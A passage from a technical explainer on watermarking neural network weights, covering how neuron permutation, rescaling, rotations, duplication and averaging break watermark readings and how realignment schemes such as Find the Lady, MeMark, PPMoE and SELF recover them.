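For inputs of 1 and 2, the neurons return 7 and 3, and the output is 21 + 6 = 27. Swapping the neurons only reverses the order of the two terms. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights raises its result to 14, but halving its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5 keeps its contribution at 21. Any positive factor c works the same way, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z).

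A layer of 128 neurons has about 10²¹⁵ possible orders, so an owner cannot try them one by one the way a detector can try rotation angles.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow further changes. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector z by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by a matrix W_K to get a key. It then compares two tokens through the product of one's query and the other's key, which depends on the weights only through W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix P, someone can replace W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

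W_Q P × P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

If P is a rotation, it turns every query and key by the same angle. For instance, the query (1, 0) and the key (2, 1) have a product of 2. A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 2), whose product is still 2. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, note that many models allow only a restricted form of this change. These models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, so P has to rotate and scale each pair separately.

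Rotating weights involves no interpolation and leaves no blank corners. Apart from rounding, the inverse rotation restores them exactly.

### Why a reading at fixed positions fails

Yusuke Uchida and colleagues introduced one of the first weight watermarks in 2017. Training adjusts a chosen layer until secret weighted sums of its weights have the right signs, and each sign encodes one bit of the watermark.

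Suppose the secret multipliers for one bit are +1, +1, −1 and +1. The incoming weights in the small network are 1, 3, 5 and −1, so the sum is 1 + 3 − 5 − 1 = −2, which stands for 0. After the neurons swap places, the weights are 5, −1, 1 and 3, and the sum is 6, which stands for 1. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights instead gives 2 + 6 − 5 − 1 = 2, which also stands for 1. Either change flips the bit without changing any of the network's outputs.

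In *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) reordered the neurons in the watermarked layers of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The share of successful verifications fell to zero for all four watermarks they tried, including Uchida's.

### Putting the neurons back in order

Li and colleagues' remedy is to identify each neuron by its responses. Before releasing the network, the owner prepares 160 artificial inputs, adjusting each until every neuron in the layer returns either about 0 or about 2.5. The 160 responses give each neuron its own binary code, which remains recognizable even with 40 percent of its digits wrong. The owner later runs the same inputs through a suspect network and sorts the neurons by their codes. This method sorted a layer of 128 neurons with 97 to 98 percent accuracy, compared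 with 1 percent when ordinary training images were used as inputs.

The next table gives the percentage of successful verifications on ResNet-18 after realignment, averaged over three image datasets. For these tests, Li and colleagues prepared the inputs using the original network and fine-tuned and pruned versions of it.

| Change to the network | Uchida | Passport | Greedy residuals | MTLSign |
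|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Fine-tuning and permutation | 90.3 | 75.2 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| Pruning and permutation | 74.3 | 76.5 | 82.6 | 83.9 |

Every row includes a permutation, so the table does not show how much of the loss in the lower rows comes from misplaced neurons and how much from damage to the watermark itself.

*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) compares the weights directly, without special inputs. For each neuron of the original network, the method finds the suspect neuron whose incoming weights have the highest cosine similarity. It moves that neuron back to the original position, reorders the next layer's inputs to match, and continues with the next layer. This can distinguish even neurons that behave alike. In one pair, the outputs had a similarity of 1 but the weights had a similarity of −0.02.

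Cosine similarity ignores length, so the program also recognizes a rescaled neuron. The ratio of the lengths then gives the factor to undo. De Sousa Trias and colleagues added a check on length to catch rescaling that isn't compensated in the next layer and so changes the network's behavior. In their demonstration, an altered network stopped detecting pedestrians although every cosine similarity was still 1.

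The researchers shuffled the neurons in one layer of each of nine networks, altered the weights, and counted how many neurons the program returned to their original positions. It returned all of them after fine-tuning for up to 10 percent of the original training time. Storing each weight in 4 bits ruined the four ImageNet classifiers, but the program still returned all their neurons to the correct positions.

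Neurons were harder to realign in the object detector YOLO-v5n. After De Sousa Trias and colleagues set the smallest 91 percent of the layer's weights to zero, the program returned only 66 percent of the neurons to their original positions, although the detector's error rose only from 48.7 to 50 percent. Realignment can therefore fail while a network is still useful. They attribute this to connections that carry information around the pruned layer. In a separate test with Uchida's watermark, shuffling the neurons destroyed the match with the owner's message, and realignment restored it.

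### When the number of neurons changes

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad et al., 2026) tests realignment on spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and fire when the total reaches a threshold. The watermark appears in the neurons' internal states when the owner supplies a secret input. For each bit, the key specifies a neuron and a time, and the bit is 1 if the neuron's state is at or above its firing threshold then.

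Each of 20 copies of SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million weights, was given a different 64-bit message. Verification required 51 matching bits, a threshold set from trials with wrong keys. Treating each bit as a coin flip gives the same threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a million. The copies matched 59.4 bits on average. Shuffling the neurons reduced this to 32.6, about what guessing would give, and no copy passed. To restore the original order, the owner runs ordinary inputs through both the suspect network and the released original, then pairs the neurons that respond alike. All 20 copies then passed, with exactly as many matching bits as before the shuffling.

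A copier can also change the number of neurons. In the small ReLU network, replacing the first neuron, which has an outgoing weight of 3, with two copies that have outgoing weights of 1.5 each gives the same output. Riaño and colleagues duplicated every neuron this way in a smaller spiking network, which increased each layer from 128 neurons to 256, and then shuffled them. The outputs barely changed, but 56 percent of the bits were wrong when read directly. After the program matched the original 128 neurons to the 256, every bit was right. Aligning an unrelated network in the same way left 53 percent of the bits wrong, so the matching does not produce the message by itself.

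Scaling works differently in these networks because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights changes when it fires. The copier therefore has to multiply the neuron's threshold too. The watermark survives this combined change because the owner reads each state relative to the threshold.

### When a rotation mixes the coordinates

Pairing neurons works only while each neuron can be recognized individually. Rotating the query coordinates by 45 degrees makes each new column of W_Q an equal mixture of two old columns. If the old columns were perpendicular and equally long, the new column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to both, and reordering the columns cannot restore the original matrix.

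The owner has to estimate the mixing matrix instead. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) does this with matrix products that the changes preserve and a least-squares fit, which finds the matrix that minimizes the squared difference.

PPMoE watermarks language models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The owner keeps an unmarked base model secret and prepares a set of small weight changes, one for each possible symbol at each position of a code. Each licensee receives the base model plus the changes that spell out that licensee's code. To read the code in a suspect copy, the owner aligns the copy with the base model, subtracts the base weights and calculates what fraction of each prepared change remains. This fraction should be 1 for the changes in the copy and 0 for the others.

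Liu and colleagues recovered the full codes after common function-preserving changes to the weights. Of the two measured amounts, the first was at least 0.996 and the second was at most 0.001.

### Reading what the changes preserve

The owner could avoid realignment by reading a property that none of these changes affects. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is a natural candidate, since the matrix P cancels in it. Reordering the coordinates of the token vectors still reorders its rows and columns. With Π as the reordering, the product becomes

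Π W_Q W_Kᵀ Πᵀ

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses the singular values of this product, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. Reordering the axes does not change the amount of stretching, so the values stay the same under both the reordering and the paired matrices. *SELF* combines them with the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K, which stay the same for a similar reason.

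SELF is a fingerprint, so it carries no message. Singular values would also have less capacity for a message than the full weights, just as Fourier magnitudes have less than the full image.

A copier can still change these products without changing the model's outputs. Transformers usually multiply each coordinate of a token's vector by a learned factor before applying W_Q and W_K, so the copier can double one factor and halve the corresponding rows of both matrices. The owner can cancel the effect by multiplying the factors into the matrices before computing the products.

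In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) embed a watermark by altering 50 rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors. They calculate a set of numbers from the query and key matrices, then alter each row so that combining it with those numbers in a secret order gives a result close to zero. To detect the watermark, the owner checks whether the secret order gives smaller results than random orders do. A common scale factor doesn't affect detection, which depends only on how the results rank.

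However, this scheme also needs realignment if someone has reordered the vector coordinates. The owner first restores their order by cosine similarity with the original table, as in *Find the Lady*. Guo and colleagues list permutation, scaling and invertible matrices among the attacks that the scheme resists, but they report no recovery rates for them. They measured the effects of other changes on Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B. After Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, 76 to 100 percent of the altered rows remained in the top fifth of the ranking, depending on the settings. The suggested detection threshold is 60 percent, and 20 percent would be expected by chance.

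In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a Fourier transform of the small filters in a convolutional layer and show that certain components hardly change during training if the layer receives only smooth, low-frequency input. To guarantee such input, they put the watermark in an extra module beside the main network and remove fine detail from the module's input.

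Scaling and permutation change these components. Multiplying a filter by 10 multiplies its components by 10, and reordering the filters reorders them, so the owner still has to match the filters before comparing components by cosine similarity. In tests on AlexNet with four image collections, all the components matched after scaling by 10 and by 100 and after two permutations. The scaling result follows from the definition of cosine similarity, so the tests after fine-tuning are more informative. All the components matched in those tests too, in both AlexNet and ResNet-18.

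### Writing the message as a rearrangement

Fernandez and colleagues use the symmetries to store data, which could let a company identify the customer who leaked its model. For each layer, the company chooses 256 of the possible neuron orders, and the order it uses in a customer's copy encodes one byte. It can use scalings and query-key rotations in the same way. Since every version computes the same function, embedding the data needs no training and takes seconds.

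To read a byte, the company applies all 256 choices to the original weights and picks the version closest to the suspect copy. Fernandez and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, whose copies held 32 to 160 bytes. The full reading takes about 20 minutes and recovered at least 99.4 percent of the bytes after adding noise, reducing the weights to 3 bits, pruning half the weights or fine-tuning. A faster reading that used only 100 rows of each matrix recovered as little as 51 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for guessing. Rounding changed 1.8 percent of predicted tokens when all three kinds of choice were combined.

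Anyone who knows the method can shuffle, scale and rotate the weights again, which replaces the message without degrading the network. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this but do not test it. The company could still show that the network is a copy of its own, but not who leaked it. Guo and colleagues say the scheme resists scaling and invertible matrices, but this is true only if the attacker does not alter the particular shuffling, scaling and rotation that encode the message.

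Realignment erases such a message too, since it restores the original order. An owner could still use both kinds of watermark in one network by reading the arrangement first, then realigning the weights and reading the other watermark from them.

### Attackers who know the scheme

Shuffling neurons requires no key and hardly any knowledge of the watermark. A better-informed attacker would try to prevent realignment. Li and colleagues mention, but did not test, that an attacker could rescale neurons to make their codes ambiguous. For example, halving a neuron's output turns 2.5 into 1.25, midway between the two values a digit can take. They suggest normalizing the weights or using fewer possible values per digit, but they already use two, the minimum.

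Riaño and colleagues tested an attack on the matching in which the attacker knew everything except the key and fine-tuned the network to make its neurons respond more alike. The program still matched 98.4 percent of them and recovered every bit. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced correct matches further, to 82.8 percent. But it also changed the network's loss by 0.385, compared with 0.008 for the attack, so the attack may have been too mild.

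In another test, the attacker pushed all 32,768 internal states toward their thresholds, not knowing which ones held the message. About 6 percent of the bits changed, with little harm to the network. On average this leaves 30 of 32 bits correct, just enough for detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

The most damaging attack used the exact version of the network from before the watermark was embedded. Restoring the 0.1 percent of weights that differed most raised the bit error rate from 12 to 25 percent with almost no loss of performance. Related networks were much less useful. However, an attacker who had the unmarked version could simply use it instead of removing the watermark.

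PPMoE lets the owner read the code either from the weights or by entering secret trigger phrases and seeing which experts the model selects. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how the scheme reserves experts and deleted the least-used quarter of the experts in the watermarked layers. The accuracy of the trigger reading fell to between 69 and 77 percent, but the weight reading stayed at 100 percent because the attacker had not changed the weights that hold the code. Another attacker, who knew the algorithm but had to guess the triggers, retrained the part of the model that selects experts. The trigger reading still recovered every symbol.

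Tang and colleagues consider someone who finds the extra module and overwrites it. They trained the network to fail if its weights change, and adding noise to the module cut AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90 to 44 percent. For ResNet-18, accuracy fell only from 92 to 72 percent. Without this training, the noise did not affect accuracy, which suggests that the module contributed little to the networks' predictions. A stronger test would remove the module completely, fine-tune the rest of the network, and measure how much accuracy returns.

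### Averaging two networks

People also combine networks by interpolating their weights, either to merge their abilities or to blur the watermarks in several copies. If a share t of each weight comes from network A and the rest from network B, a watermark that the owner reads as a weighted sum s follows a simple rule:

s(t × A + (1 − t) × B) = t × s(A) + (1 − t) × s(B)

The bit in the earlier example had a sum of −2. Averaging that network equally with an unmarked one whose sum is +1 gives −0.5, so the bit does not change. If the unmarked network's sum is +4, the average is +1 and the bit flips. A watermark with sums far from zero is therefore more robust to averaging.

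Averaging two networks' weights makes sense only if their neurons correspond. Averaging the small ReLU network with its own swapped version gives both neurons incoming weights of 3 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 2.5. For inputs of −1 and 1, the two equivalent networks both return 6, but their average returns 0.

Customers might try to erase messages written as rearrangements of neurons by averaging their copies. Averaging copies with different neuron orders would probably ruin the model, so they would have to align the copies first. If they aligned every copy with one customer's, the result would still carry that customer's message, and they would need to shuffle the weights again to remove it.

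In PPMoE, all copies share the base model's order, so licensees can average them directly. The owner then measures fractions of the original changes. For example, if two licensees have different symbols at one position, the average of their copies contains half of each change. The owner looks for the group of licensees whose codes would produce these fractions. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the size of the largest group in which Liu and colleagues identified every member in all trials. The second is the size of the largest group in which they identified at least one member in all trials.

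| Code | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 8 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

The results were the same for all five models tested, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. With more licensees, different groups are more likely to produce the same fractions, so the owner needs a longer code or more symbols. Licensees could also make the task harder by mixing their copies in unequal shares or differently in each layer.

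Guo and colleagues averaged up to eight users' copies. With their best settings for Llama3-8B, they could still detect all eight users, but they could detect fewer with other settings. Detection also became harder as the group grew.

These copies differ only in their watermarks, so they are an easier case than merged networks that were fine-tuned for different tasks. If a PPMoE copy contributes 30 percent of such a merger and the other network has no watermark, the owner should measure amounts near 0.3 instead of 1, plus errors wherever the fine-tuning resembles one of the prepared changes. The averaging rule does not apply to merging methods that discard small changes or keep only those whose direction most of the networks share.
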